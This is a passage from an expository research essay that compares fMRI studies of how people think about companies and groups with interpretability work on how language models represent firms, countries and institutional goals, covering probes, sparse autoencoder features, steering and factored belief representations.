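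Again, activity didn't differ between the person and the company. But this task had no inanimate control, so the only baseline was rest. Averaged over the three regions, activity was above rest for both the person (*d* = 0.65) and the company (*d* = 0.51). In the right temporo-parietal junction, however, which is the region with the best evidence for representing beliefs, the signal barely changed from rest for either the person (−0.004%) or the company (−0.019%). So the finding that matters most for predicting behaviour depends on the other two regions, whose role is less specific.

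### Equal averages and distinct patterns

A brain region could respond equally strongly to people and groups and still represent them differently. Contreras, Schirmer and colleagues tested this in *Common Brain Regions with Distinct Patterns of Neural Responses during Mentalizing* (2013), using photographs of groups of 3 to 180 people. A blue border marked either the whole group or one member as the target. Participants judged how much the target would enjoy a long car ride, which requires thinking about minds, or how well the target would stay afloat, which doesn't. In the first experiment, with 25 participants, the regions linked to theory of mind responded more to the car-ride question for both groups and single members.

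The second experiment had 14 participants, each of whom saw all 80 photographs in both versions, so that the data for groups and members would be equally reliable. The researchers split the eight scanning runs into odd and even. For every voxel in the brain, they took the surrounding sphere with a radius of 8 mm, about 248 voxels, and recorded how much more each voxel in it responded to the car-ride question than to the floating question. They then compared these patterns between odd and even runs. If the pattern for groups in one half resembles the pattern for groups in the other half more than it resembles the pattern for members, and the pattern for members likewise matches members better than groups, then the sphere carries information about whether the participant was judging a group or a member.

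An invented example with four voxels shows why the averages can miss this.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, odd runs | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Group, even runs | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Member, odd runs | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member, even runs | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The average is 2 in every row, so averages alone would show no difference between groups and members. But the two group patterns correlate at 0.95, as do the two member patterns, while the group pattern from odd runs correlates with the member pattern from even runs at −0.95. Real patterns are far noisier and differ much less, but the same principle applies.

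Contreras and colleagues found such differences in the dorsal (upper) medial prefrontal cortex, the medial parietal cortex (which includes the precuneus), the left temporo-parietal junction and the left anterior temporal lobe. Average activity in these areas did not differ detectably between groups and members. As a check, they divided the photographs at random into two sets and repeated the analysis. It could not distinguish the random sets in any of these areas, but it apparently could in another area of the left temporal lobe, so the method may produce some false positives.

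The result was weaker in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex. When the researchers analysed groups and members separately, member patterns there were not reliably more similar to one another than to group patterns (*p* = 0.12). The right temporo-parietal junction wasn't among the areas that distinguished groups from members.

It's also not entirely clear what the patterns distinguish. Participants judged how much a group would enjoy the ride together and how much a member would enjoy it alone. For the floating question, they imagined the group in a life raft and the member in inflatable armbands. Subtracting the response to the floating question should remove the effect of the blue border, which was the same for both questions, but it can't remove the difference between a car full of people and a car with one person in it. The groups were also just people in photographs, with no stated purpose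 or rules, which makes the study less relevant to institutions than Jenkins and colleagues' sentences about United Food Corp.

Neither team tried to use the patterns to identify what the group believed or wanted. This might be possible, since *Mentalizing regions represent distributed, continuous, and abstract dimensions of others' beliefs* (Koster-Hale, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) reports that patterns in these regions carry information about features of other people's beliefs. But to show that a brain represents a group's goal, a researcher would need to distinguish, for example, a company that wants to protect its customers from one that wants to hide its mistakes, which is much harder than distinguishing a company from a person.

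Delplanque, Heleven and Van Overwalle (2019), in *Neural representations of Groups and Stereotypes using fMRI repetition suppression*, came somewhat closer by separating a group's identity from what people believe about its members. A brain area usually responds less when the information it represents is repeated, so they had 39 participants read pairs of sentences such as "A police officer gives a ticket" and "A police officer makes an arrest". Repeating the group reduced activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, while repeating the stereotype with a different group reduced it in the medial prefrontal cortex. The researchers had not expected the posterior cingulate location and called for further studies to confirm it. Because the sentences were about individual group members, the study fits the population account better than the agent account.

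### Small samples and imagined members

The experiment did not find a difference between companies and people, but one may still exist. With 19 participants, an observed difference must be at least about half a standard deviation to reach statistical significance. If the true difference were that large, the experiment would have missed it roughly half the time. The response to companies in the right temporo-parietal junction exceeded the control by only 0.56 standard deviations, so a fairly substantial difference between companies and people could have gone undetected.

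Contreras and colleagues' data include a possible example. In the ventral (lower) medial prefrontal cortex, the average response was 0.83 for groups and 0.50 for members in the first experiment, and 0.47 and 0.23 in the second. Neither difference was significant (*p* = 0.08 and *p* > 0.11), but two nearly significant results in the same direction are better evidence for a modest difference than for none. However, the researchers examined seven regions, so a coincidence like this in one of them wouldn't be very surprising.

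A more serious problem is that participants may have been thinking about individual people. Someone who reads that United Food Corp. was sure of something might picture an analyst, a boardroom or the chief executive, and the same brain regions would then respond because the reader was thinking about people. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but give three reasons to think it less likely. They never mentioned or showed individuals in the company condition. Participants in the first experiment had interpreted such sentences as being about the group. And Waytz and Young (2011), in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, had found that the more people attribute a mind to a group, the less they attribute minds to its members.

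These reasons help only a little. Participants can picture a chief executive without prompting, and the people who filled in the questionnaire weren't the people in the scanner. The trade-off is real but may be small for companies. Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, had 117 students in Tokyo read about a food company that was either close-knit or loosely organised. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the company's capacity to think, plan and decide at an average of 3.85 if it was close-knit and 2.62 if it was loosely organised. They rated its workers' capacity at 3.43 and 3.64 respectively. So students who saw the company as a strong agent still saw its workers as agents.

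Contreras and colleagues had a better reply to the narrower objection that participants answered every question about a group by picturing one typical member. If they had, the patterns for groups and members shouldn't have differed. But participants could still have pictured several members and averaged their reactions, as the population account would predict. *Neural mechanisms of predicting individual preferences based on group membership* makes this more plausible, since it reports that people also use the theory-of-mind regions when they predict an *individual's* behaviour from what they have learned about a group.

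The control sentences also have problems. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2020) found more activity in theory-of-mind regions when a statement mentioned a person, whether it was about morals, facts or preferences. Jenkins and colleagues' control sentences mentioned no person, so some of the difference may arise because the other sentences named a person or a company that brought people to mind. In *How unexpected events are processed in theory of mind regions*, McManus, Dungan and colleagues (2023) tested another proposal, that these regions respond to the difference between what we expect of someone and what we observe. Readers might be a little surprised by a company that is sure of something without much data, but probably not by statistics that show a decline.

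People may be able to predict what institutions will do without attributing mental states to them. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people have a second intuitive theory for institutions, based on roles and the rules attached to them. This resembles Allison's organisational process model. Someone might expect a food company to recall contaminated asparagus because that is what food companies are supposed to do. To test this, the experiment would have needed another control, such as a company that follows a written procedure whatever the result.

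The closest study to a replication is *Are corporations people too?* (2014), in which Mark Plitt and colleagues scanned people who read about actions by corporations and individuals. They found "strikingly similar" brain networks for the two, including theory-of-mind regions, along with a small emotional bias against corporations. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The neuroscience of corporations* (2015), only some of the 40 participants read these stories, while the others read encyclopedia descriptions of random nouns. The study supports the general finding of shared regions, but because the task was about moral judgment, it doesn't settle whether participants were thinking about the corporations' members.

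### What carries over to networks

The separate localising task should work well for networks. A researcher can train a probe only on texts about what individual people want, then apply it unchanged to texts about companies. If the probe works on both, the model uses something similar for both, but the researcher would still need member replacement to find out whether the probe detects the company's goal or its managers' goals. The model could also have a direction that distinguishes companies from people, just as Contreras and colleagues found different patterns within shared brain regions.

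Matched sentences also work with language models, and are easier to use there. Jenkins and colleagues couldn't show a participant all three versions of the rutabaga statement, because the participant would remember the earlier ones. A language model given a fresh prompt doesn't retain the previous one, so a researcher can compare all three versions directly. The asparagus task is also worth copying, with a proper control added.

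Averaging over a region is not worth copying in a network. There is no known equivalent of the temporo-parietal junction that researchers could find in the same place in every model, and averaging the thousands of numbers in an activation would discard most of the information. Researchers can also time their measurements more precisely in a network, reading the activation at the company's name and again at every later word. The fMRI signal lags behind brain activity by several seconds, so Jenkins and colleagues averaged it over seconds 6 to 10 of each trial.

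The statistics also change, because ten thousand prompts given to one model are still evidence about only one model, whereas nineteen volunteers are a sample of people, though a small one. The prompts also need to cover many institutions. Jenkins and colleagues used ten runs, each with its own theme, such as food production or music sales, and its own company. Ten companies are a narrow basis for conclusions about companies in general.

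Researchers have only crude ways to change what a volunteer's brain represents. Jenkins and colleagues mention an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the right temporo-parietal junction affected how people used beliefs in moral judgments, but such stimulation disturbs a whole region and can't replace one goal with another. In an artificial neural network, a researcher can try steering the represented goal from "protect the customers" to "hide the mistake" and see whether the model predicts that United Food Corp. will cover up its mistake with the asparagus.

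## When training to predict text favours a separate variable for an institution

Steering a network's representation of a company's goal can work only if the network has a variable for that goal, meaning one or more directions in its activations that represent the goal and little else. Training rewards only accurate prediction of the next token, so such a variable should develop only if it improves those predictions or develops alongside something that does.

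Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied a general version of this problem by asking whether a network trained on the combined output of several hidden processes represents each process separately or only the combination. Their data were artificial sequences of numbers with no companies in them, but their theory can be used to calculate what a variable for a firm's goal would add to a prediction.

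### Hidden processes and predictive vectors

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn, and makes more faulty parts when worn. An observer who sees only the parts can't know the machine's state, but can keep a probability for each state and revise both after every part. The two probabilities add up to one, so the observer needs to store only one number. If the machine had three states, the observer would need to store two numbers.

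Shai and colleagues call such a list of probabilities the predictive vector, because it contains everything that the past reveals about the future. Two histories that lead to the same predictive vector call for the same predictions about every later part. When a new token x arrives, the vector η changes to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities, for each pair of states, that the process moves from the first to the second while emitting x. The denominator, where 1 is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one. This update is Bayes' rule, applied once per token. An earlier paper from the same group, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), reports that a linear map recovers these vectors from the activations of a transformer (the usual design for language models) trained on a three-state process.

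If there is a second machine with two states, the observer could store either a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers, or one probability for each machine, which takes two. Shai and colleagues call the first a joint representation and the second a factored one. If the machines wear out independently, the factored representation loses nothing, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the probability of any combination. But if both run on the same bad power supply, trouble with one makes trouble with the other more likely, and the factored representation loses that information.

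For N processes, where process n has a predictive vector with dₙ entries, the two representations need

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions

Factoring is lossless if the processes are conditionally independent, which means that once the observer has seen a token, it can revise its beliefs about each process without using its beliefs about the others. In symbols, T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾, where ⊗ combines the separate tables into one large table. This condition is weaker than full independence because one process may influence another, as long as the influence runs through outputs that the observer can see.

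### Ten dimensions instead of 242

Shai and colleagues combined five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional predictive vector. At every step each process emitted a symbol, and the researchers coded the five symbols as a single number from 0 to 431. The transformer received only these numbers, with no sign that each one stood for five symbols. A joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one needs 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

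When the five processes were independent, the network learned the factored representation. Training reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations from about 100 to 11. The theory predicts 10 for a factored representation, while a joint one would need 135 on the same measure. The directions for different processes were also nearly perpendicular. The main network had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but a network with 480 gave similar results, so lack of room doesn't explain the factoring.

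In the second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the behaviour of each depended on the symbols emitted by those before it. Factoring is still lossless in this case, and the network again ended up using about 10 dimensions.

In the third experiment, the researchers replaced tokens with random ones, with a probability of up to 0.5. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are real, its beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, and factoring them loses accuracy. At every noise level, the network still collapsed to roughly 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. It expanded only later, as further training recovered the lost accuracy. With little noise it hardly expanded, and even with heavy noise its final state was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring. Recurrent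 networks, an older design, showed the same tendency less sharply.

### A firm with a secret plan

The following example is an inference from the theory, since nobody has run this experiment with firms. Suppose a firm secretly aims to expand or to cut back, each with probability 0.5. Each of its managers announces hiring with probability 0.8 if the firm is expanding and 0.3 if it is cutting back. Before any announcement, the probability that a given manager will announce hiring is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

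Then one manager announces hiring. By Bayes' rule, the probability of expansion rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.55 ≈ 0.727. The probability that a second manager will announce hiring becomes 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 ≈ 0.66. A model that keeps a separate estimate for each manager and treats the managers as independent would leave this probability at 0.55.

A variable for the firm's plan is also compact. With ten managers, a table covering every combination of announcements needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers, and a separate estimate for each manager needs ten. The probability of expansion is a single number, and it is enough for the best possible predictions.

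The gain in accuracy is modest, though. Training measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. With natural logarithms, accounting for the first manager's action reduces the average error on the second from 0.688 to 0.656, or about 5%. In a large firm, where many earlier announcements have made the plan nearly certain, the gain for each further manager approaches 0.13. If a network first learns to treat managers separately, as the noisy sequences suggest it might, a gain this small may not be enough for it to learn anything about the firm.

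It also matters that the plan is secret. If the board published its plan before the managers acted on it, the case would resemble the chain of processes, because the influence connecting the managers would appear in the text. The model would have to remember the plan but not infer it.

Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, discuss a puzzle with the same form, in which someone secretly picks one of two biased coins and flips only that coin while an observer tries to predict the flips. The flips correspond to managers' announcements, and the choice of coin corresponds to the firm's plan. They trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two three-state processes. A linear map from its activations recovered the beliefs an ideal observer would hold, including the probability of each process, with an R² of about 0.985 (1 would be perfect),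 against 0.45 for an untrained network. So a network can learn to infer a hidden cause that stays fixed for a whole sequence, at least when there are only two candidates.

But a head count would work just as well in the hiring example. The probability of expansion can be calculated from just the number of managers who have announced hiring and the number who haven't, as the numbers of heads and tails are enough for the coins. Ray and colleagues leave open whether a network stores such beliefs or computes them from running tallies. A model that predicts 0.66 might therefore represent the firm's plan, or it might only count managers, which would fit the population account.

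### A shared mood and a cheaper robot

Something other than a plan could be the shared cause. Suppose the firm has no plan, but its managers all read the same business news and are either all optimistic or all gloomy, each with probability 0.5. Optimistic managers announce hiring with probability 0.8 and gloomy ones with probability 0.3, so every number in the example stays the same. A model trained on these announcements would benefit exactly as much from a shared variable for the managers' mood as from one for the firm's plan, and we couldn't tell which it had learned from any number of such announcements.

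A model that represents the firm's goal and a model that represents only a disposition to hire make different predictions when hiring stops being the best way to expand. Suppose robots become cheaper than staff after the first announcement. Managers of an expanding firm now announce hiring with probability 0.4, because many of them order robots instead, while the probability for a retrenching firm stays at 0.3. If the model that represents the goal knows about the robots, it lowers its prediction for the second manager from 0.66 to 0.727 × 0.4 + 0.273 × 0.3 ≈ 0.37, while the other model's prediction stays at 0.66.

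This is means switching applied to hiring, and it matches a formal definition of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that buys robots when they become the cheaper way to grow meets this definition, but a mood that makes people hire doesn't. However, optimistic managers who each want a bigger department might buy robots too.

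A model could also predict the effect of robots correctly by learning one more rule, that optimistic firms hire less when robots are cheap. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) offer a way to decide when a goal explains a system's behaviour better than a set of rules. They calculate how probable the behaviour is if the system pursues one of several goals, and how probable it is if the system is a "device" that reacts to its immediate surroundings, then compare the two using Bayes' rule.

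In their test, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When it went straight to one balloon, the test favoured the goal explanation by more than 900 to 1. When it moved along the walls, a simple rule about turning at walls explained its path far better than a goal of avoiding them. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

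If a firm appears only in stories about hiring, the rule "optimistic firms hire" is as short as the goal "this firm wants to grow", so training does little to favour either, as with the thermostat. If the stories also include cheap robots, a rival up for sale, a strike and a tax on new buildings, a network that relies on rules needs another one for each situation. A network that represents the goal can combine it with what it has learned about robots, strikes and taxes from texts about other firms.

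### When the data reward a goal variable

One condition for training to reward a goal variable is therefore that circumstances vary. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a related theorem that any agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem is about agents that act, so it supports the same conclusion for text predictors only by analogy.

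Staff turnover can also favour a separate variable for the institution. If the same ten managers run a firm in every training document, their individual records may predict the firm's behaviour as well as its purpose does. But if managers leave and their successors carry on in the same way, a model that relies on personal records has to learn about each newcomer from scratch, which a variable for the firm avoids. Turnover alone doesn't favour representing a goal over representing a routine, since both can survive a change of staff.

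The purpose also has to last long enough to help with prediction. Suppose that between the two announcements there is a 50% chance that the firm tosses a coin to choose a new plan. The prediction for the second manager then falls from 0.66 to 0.61. If the firm always tosses the coin, the prediction returns to 0.55 because knowing the old plan no longer helps.

The number of institutions probably also matters, because a network trained on only a few can memorise how each one behaves. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports that transformers trained on up to about 64 regression tasks did well on those tasks but couldn't solve new ones, while transformers trained on many more tasks could. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test error rose during training as training error fell when there were 10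 tasks, but both fell when there were 100. By analogy, a network trained on news about a handful of famous companies might learn each company's history separately, while one trained on news about thousands might learn to infer what an unfamiliar company is trying to do.

According to *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models fine-tuned on data that only implied a fact could then state that fact and use it in other tasks. A network could in principle infer a ministry's purpose in the same way, from hundreds of reports that never mention it.

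However, training does little to make a model learn a goal that makes no difference to the text. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. When they trained it further to predict the gravitational forces behind the orbits, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. Similarly, networks trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but in ways that left the set of legal moves correct.

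Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks group together situations that allow the same next tokens. A ministry that wants to protect farmers and one that wants to win rural votes might issue the same press releases for years, and a network trained on those releases could easily represent the two ministries in the same way. Ray and colleagues' transformer kept distinctions that its next prediction didn't require, but those distinctions mattered for later tokens. A network also isn't guaranteed to keep a summary of the past at all. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that a standard transformer can be trained to predict the next token without its internal state becoming a full set of beliefs about the hidden process.

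### From number sequences to news stories

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved closer to realistic data by having the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about once every 20 tokens. A smaller transformer trained from scratch on these documents learned to track the hidden direction. A probe of its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew fully how the text was made.

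The hidden state in this experiment contributed about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token. In the hiring example, the firm's plan contributes 0.03 nats to the prediction of a second announcement, and most words in a news story carry no information about the plan. Real goals may therefore contribute much less evidence per token than Jerpelea's planted variable, although a large model also trains on far more text.

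Searching an existing model for variables that nobody planted is harder. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged as they would be if the model were dividing its belief among several hidden states. In five of the 13 candidates found, position within the whole arrangement predicted the next token better than any single feature did, as it should for a real mixture of beliefs. All five seem to concern grammar, such as sentence complexity or the difference between first and third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and none of the candidates concerned institutions.

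Shai and colleagues expect the largest models to be under extreme pressure to factor, because they have to fit a vast number of facts into a limited number of dimensions. That is plausible, but the transformers they tested had at most 480 dimensions and four layers, and had to learn at most five processes. If large models do factor the world, it is still unknown whether they represent each of a company's managers as a separate part, the company as a single part, or both.

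The synthetic data also left out delayed effects, which make goals a difficult case. In Shai and colleagues' sequences, the probabilities of a process's next symbol were enough to determine its entire predictive vector, so any information useful for predicting later symbols also affected the prediction of the next one. A firm's plan to expand may have no effect on the next hundred words of a story but still determine how it ends. Adapting Jerpelea's method could test whether a network represents such plans early. The test would train a network on generated stories about firms with either a lasting plan or a passing mood, then check whether it represents the two differently before the point in the story when robots become cheap.

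## What probes show about named firms and countries

Researchers know more about how language models represent named firms and countries than about how they represent anyone's plans. They have predicted a town's coordinates, a company's assets and a news outlet's political slant from activations alone. They have also made a model write about Ghana when the prompt didn't mention it. A model could produce all of these results without representing any goals. The results show where a network stores information about an institution, but also that this information does little to distinguish between the four accounts.

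### How a name becomes a representation

A language model receives "United Food Corp." as several tokens. The first vector for each depends on that token alone, so "Corp" starts with the same vector in every company's name. The network has to combine the tokens in later layers. Most names need this step. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that one model's tokenizer split 97% of a large set of names into more than one token, typically three.

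*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced how two sizes of the model Gemma 2 recall facts about a named entity. The researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another and measured how much this restored the first run's answer. In the early layers, attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) merge the parts of a name into its last token. In later layers, other heads pick out the attribute the prompt asks for, such as a player's date of birth, and move it to the end of the prompt. The last token of the name is therefore a natural place for a probe.

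Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions at that token with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Some features were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for names it couldn't. One feature of the second kind responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan". When the researchers strengthened this feature in the chat version of the smaller model, the model refused nearly all questions about unfamiliar names and could even refuse one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the opposite feature led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

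The names in this study belonged to players, films, cities and songs, so the result may not hold for institutions. If it does, it complicates tests of the agent account that use invented cabinets and companies, since a model might predict less confidently for an invented ministry simply because it doesn't recognise the name.

### Locations and word statistics

The best-known early study of this kind is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama-2 models the names of almost 40,000 places and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each name. For places not used to train them, the probes predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. Other probes predicted when historical figures died. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

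Barenholtz tested this conclusion with static word vectors, which summarise which other words appear near a given word in a large body of text. Each word has one vector in every context, and no network processes the name. The average of the vectors for the words in a name predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and a person's year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Barenholtz then used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places and people that share a name. Most of the transformers' lead then disappeared. The article vectors predicted coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B did, and years of death as well as Llama-2-7B did.

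The transformers' remaining advantage over word vectors was mostly in identifying the right country or century. A probe that placed every French town at the centre of France would score well on a map of the world, but its predictions wouldn't show that Lyon is south of Paris. Every representation Barenholtz tested ordered places poorly within countries.

The same could easily happen with institutions. A food company's name tends to appear near words about food, and a defence ministry's near words about weapons. A probe could predict a good deal about both from these associations, consistent with the wording account. Probing static vectors is an easy way to measure how much of a probe's success requires a network. It doesn't explain what happens when researchers change a network's activations, as several studies of countries have done.

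### Capitals, football teams and birthday presents

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for the features that represent ten countries in Gemma 2 2B. They had the model complete prompts about each country's capital, currency and language. They then linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together across tokens, and removed features that are active in many unrelated texts. For each country, they kept the group of linked features that appeared whichever fact the prompt asked about.

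The researchers then asked about China in new words while switching off the features for China and amplifying those for Nigeria. The model gave "English" as China's language, followed by Yoruba and other Nigerian languages. Across all countries, such swaps produced the other country's capital in 98% of cases, its currency in 93% and its language in 96%. Changing both the country and the kind of fact worked in 90% of cases.

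So the same group of features can lead to "Abuja", "naira" or "English", depending on the question. This rules out a model that has only memorised complete sentences about Nigeria. It resembles the third condition for a represented goal, that the same goal leads to different actions in different circumstances, but here the question selects a fact, not an action. A looser version of the wording account is still possible, because the model may just associate "Nigeria" and "capital" with "Abuja". The result is not evidence for or against the other three accounts, since a country has a capital whatever its government, people or president may want.

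Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, steered the much larger Gemma 4 31B towards Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. For each country, they wrote 200 pairs of English sentences, one about its culture and one about a Western counterpart. They averaged the activations for each side and took the difference, scaled to length one:

v = (μ_country − μ_West) / ‖μ_country − μ_West‖

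While the model wrote, they added this direction, v, to its activations, h, at one layer: h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. The 40 test prompts didn't name any of the four countries. One began "The national football team of this country is affectionately known by the nickname". Without steering, the model named Australia's Socceroos. Steering with the four countries' directions produced Nigeria's Super Eagles, Ghana's Black Stars, Kenya's Harambee Stars and South Africa's Bafana Bafana, while a random direction produced England's Three Lions.

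Said and Shock scored the outputs with a keyword list and a language model judge. The table shows the share of answers that at least one method assigned to the intended country, and the share that both did.

| Country | Either method | Either method, random directions | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| South Africa | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Ghana | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
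| Kenya | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best strength for each country using the same prompts they used to measure the rates. The directions were also less specific than the football example suggests. At a lower strength, the Ghana direction produced Nigerian content in 39.1% of answers and Ghanaian content in 38.6%. Because the sentences used to derive the directions were about culture, steering towards Ghana provides no evidence of how the model represents the aims of Ghana's government.

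*The Culture Within* reports that the more a country's name changed a model's internal state, the more it improved the model's advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across 75 countries. In one of the paper's stories, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and in Indonesia the host should put it aside to open later. Countries with similar internal states also tended to be close in the World Values Survey, which asks individuals about their values, though these correlations were weaker (0.28 to 0.52). These results fit the population account fairly well, since the representation seems to carry facts about what people in a country do. They don't exclude the agent account, because a model could represent Indonesian manners and the Indonesian government's goals separately.

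In the same study, when the prompt falsely stated that Indonesians open presents immediately, the models usually accepted it. Across all the stories, false statements of this kind lowered the share of freely written answers that fitted the country's real norm from 58–75% to 16–43%. In one experiment with Llama, stopping the model from attending to the false sentence as it answered raised this share from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt had no false sentence. The model had kept its information about the country, but the stated norm had overridden it. Similarly, if a test story states a real ministry's purpose, the model's prediction may follow that statement and reveal little about how the model represents the ministry.

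### Balance sheets and headlines

*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) fitted a linear model to activations from Llama 3 8B to estimate financial figures for 1,986 listed US firms, including total assets, market value and return on equity. For both firms and regions, estimates from activations were usually more accurate than the model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. Naming the statistic in the prompt improved the estimates for regions. For firms, the name alone worked equally well for most variables, which means much of the financial information is available as soon as the model has read the name.

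A firm's size affects what it can do but is weak evidence of what it is trying to do. Of two companies with equal assets, one might be trying to expand and the other to shut down in an orderly way. Buckmann and colleagues' results therefore don't favour any of the four accounts. It would be useful to know how well static vectors for the same firms perform.

*The Information Content of News Embeddings* uses text embeddings, not activations at a particular token. It averages a model's final-layer activations over a whole headline, which gives one vector per headline but loses track of where in the headline the information was. It then splits each vector into four parts:

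headline = overall average + kind of event + firm identity + remainder

Suppose a vector had only one number, and that two firms each had one headline about a recall and one about earnings.

| | Recall | Earnings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Firm B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The overall average is 2. Firm A's identity adds 2 and Firm B's subtracts 2, while a recall adds 1 and earnings news subtracts 1. These terms fully account for the values in this example, but they leave a large remainder for real headlines.

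In the real data, standard firm characteristics and industry explained 25% of the variation in the ratio of firms' market value to book value. Adding Llama-2's firm-identity component and the mix of news about each firm raised this to 54% for firms left out of the fitting. The identity component partly reflects a firm's line of business, since 44% of a firm's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same industry. But it also reflects more than industry. Removing a firm's name from an earnings headline, or replacing it with the name of a similarly sized firm in the same industry, changed share price forecasts by roughly 0.6 to 0.75 standard deviations. Reversing whether the news was good or bad changed them by about 2 standard deviations.

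A firm's identity component summarises up to six years of headlines, so anything that lasted for those years could contribute to it, including a stable goal, a long-serving chief executive, a settled workforce or the habits of the press office. All four accounts therefore remain possible. The component may also include hindsight. Llama-2's advantage over an older model came mostly from firm identity and earlier coverage, and it largely disappeared for news from 2021 onwards, near the end of Llama-2's training data. According to a calculation in the paper, the model's memory of what later happened to firms could explain this. A probe for a firm's goals could have the same problem, for example by scoring a firm as unambitious because it later went bankrupt.

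*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) studies the effect of names through model outputs alone. It inserts the names of companies, countries and politicians into sentences that already determine the right answer. For example, if X's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for verification, X isn't credible, whether X is Sweden or Algeria. Yet changing the name shifted the labels that 16 models gave. Western companies got more favourable labels, while defence and pharmaceutical firms got harsher ones. But a bias by region or sector could come from the words that usually surround such names.

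Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance issues. For governance, the best probe was right about 86% of the time, and so was a simple model that used only the frequency of words and word pairs. For environmental issues, the probe was right 95% of the time and the simple model 88%. These probes detect the topic of a sentence, which is not enough to identify the firm's aims. A company that often writes about its emissions may want to reduce them, or may only want to look as if it does.

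### From lawmakers to news outlets

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) trained a probe for political slant on individual people and applied it unchanged to organisations. An earlier section suggested this method, which the brain studies also used.

Researchers gave three models a prompt for each of 552 US politicians, ending with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the output of every attention head. For each head, they trained a linear probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which uses voting records to place lawmakers on a scale from liberal to conservative. For politicians left out of the training, the best probes' predictions had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the true scores. When they shuffled the scores at random, the correlation was about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes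 did no better overall.

Next, they gave the models prompts for 400 news outlets, ending with "[outlet] reported that", and applied the same probes without retraining. The average prediction of the 32 best heads correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 in the three models. Politically balanced panels of analysts produced those ratings by scoring individual articles.

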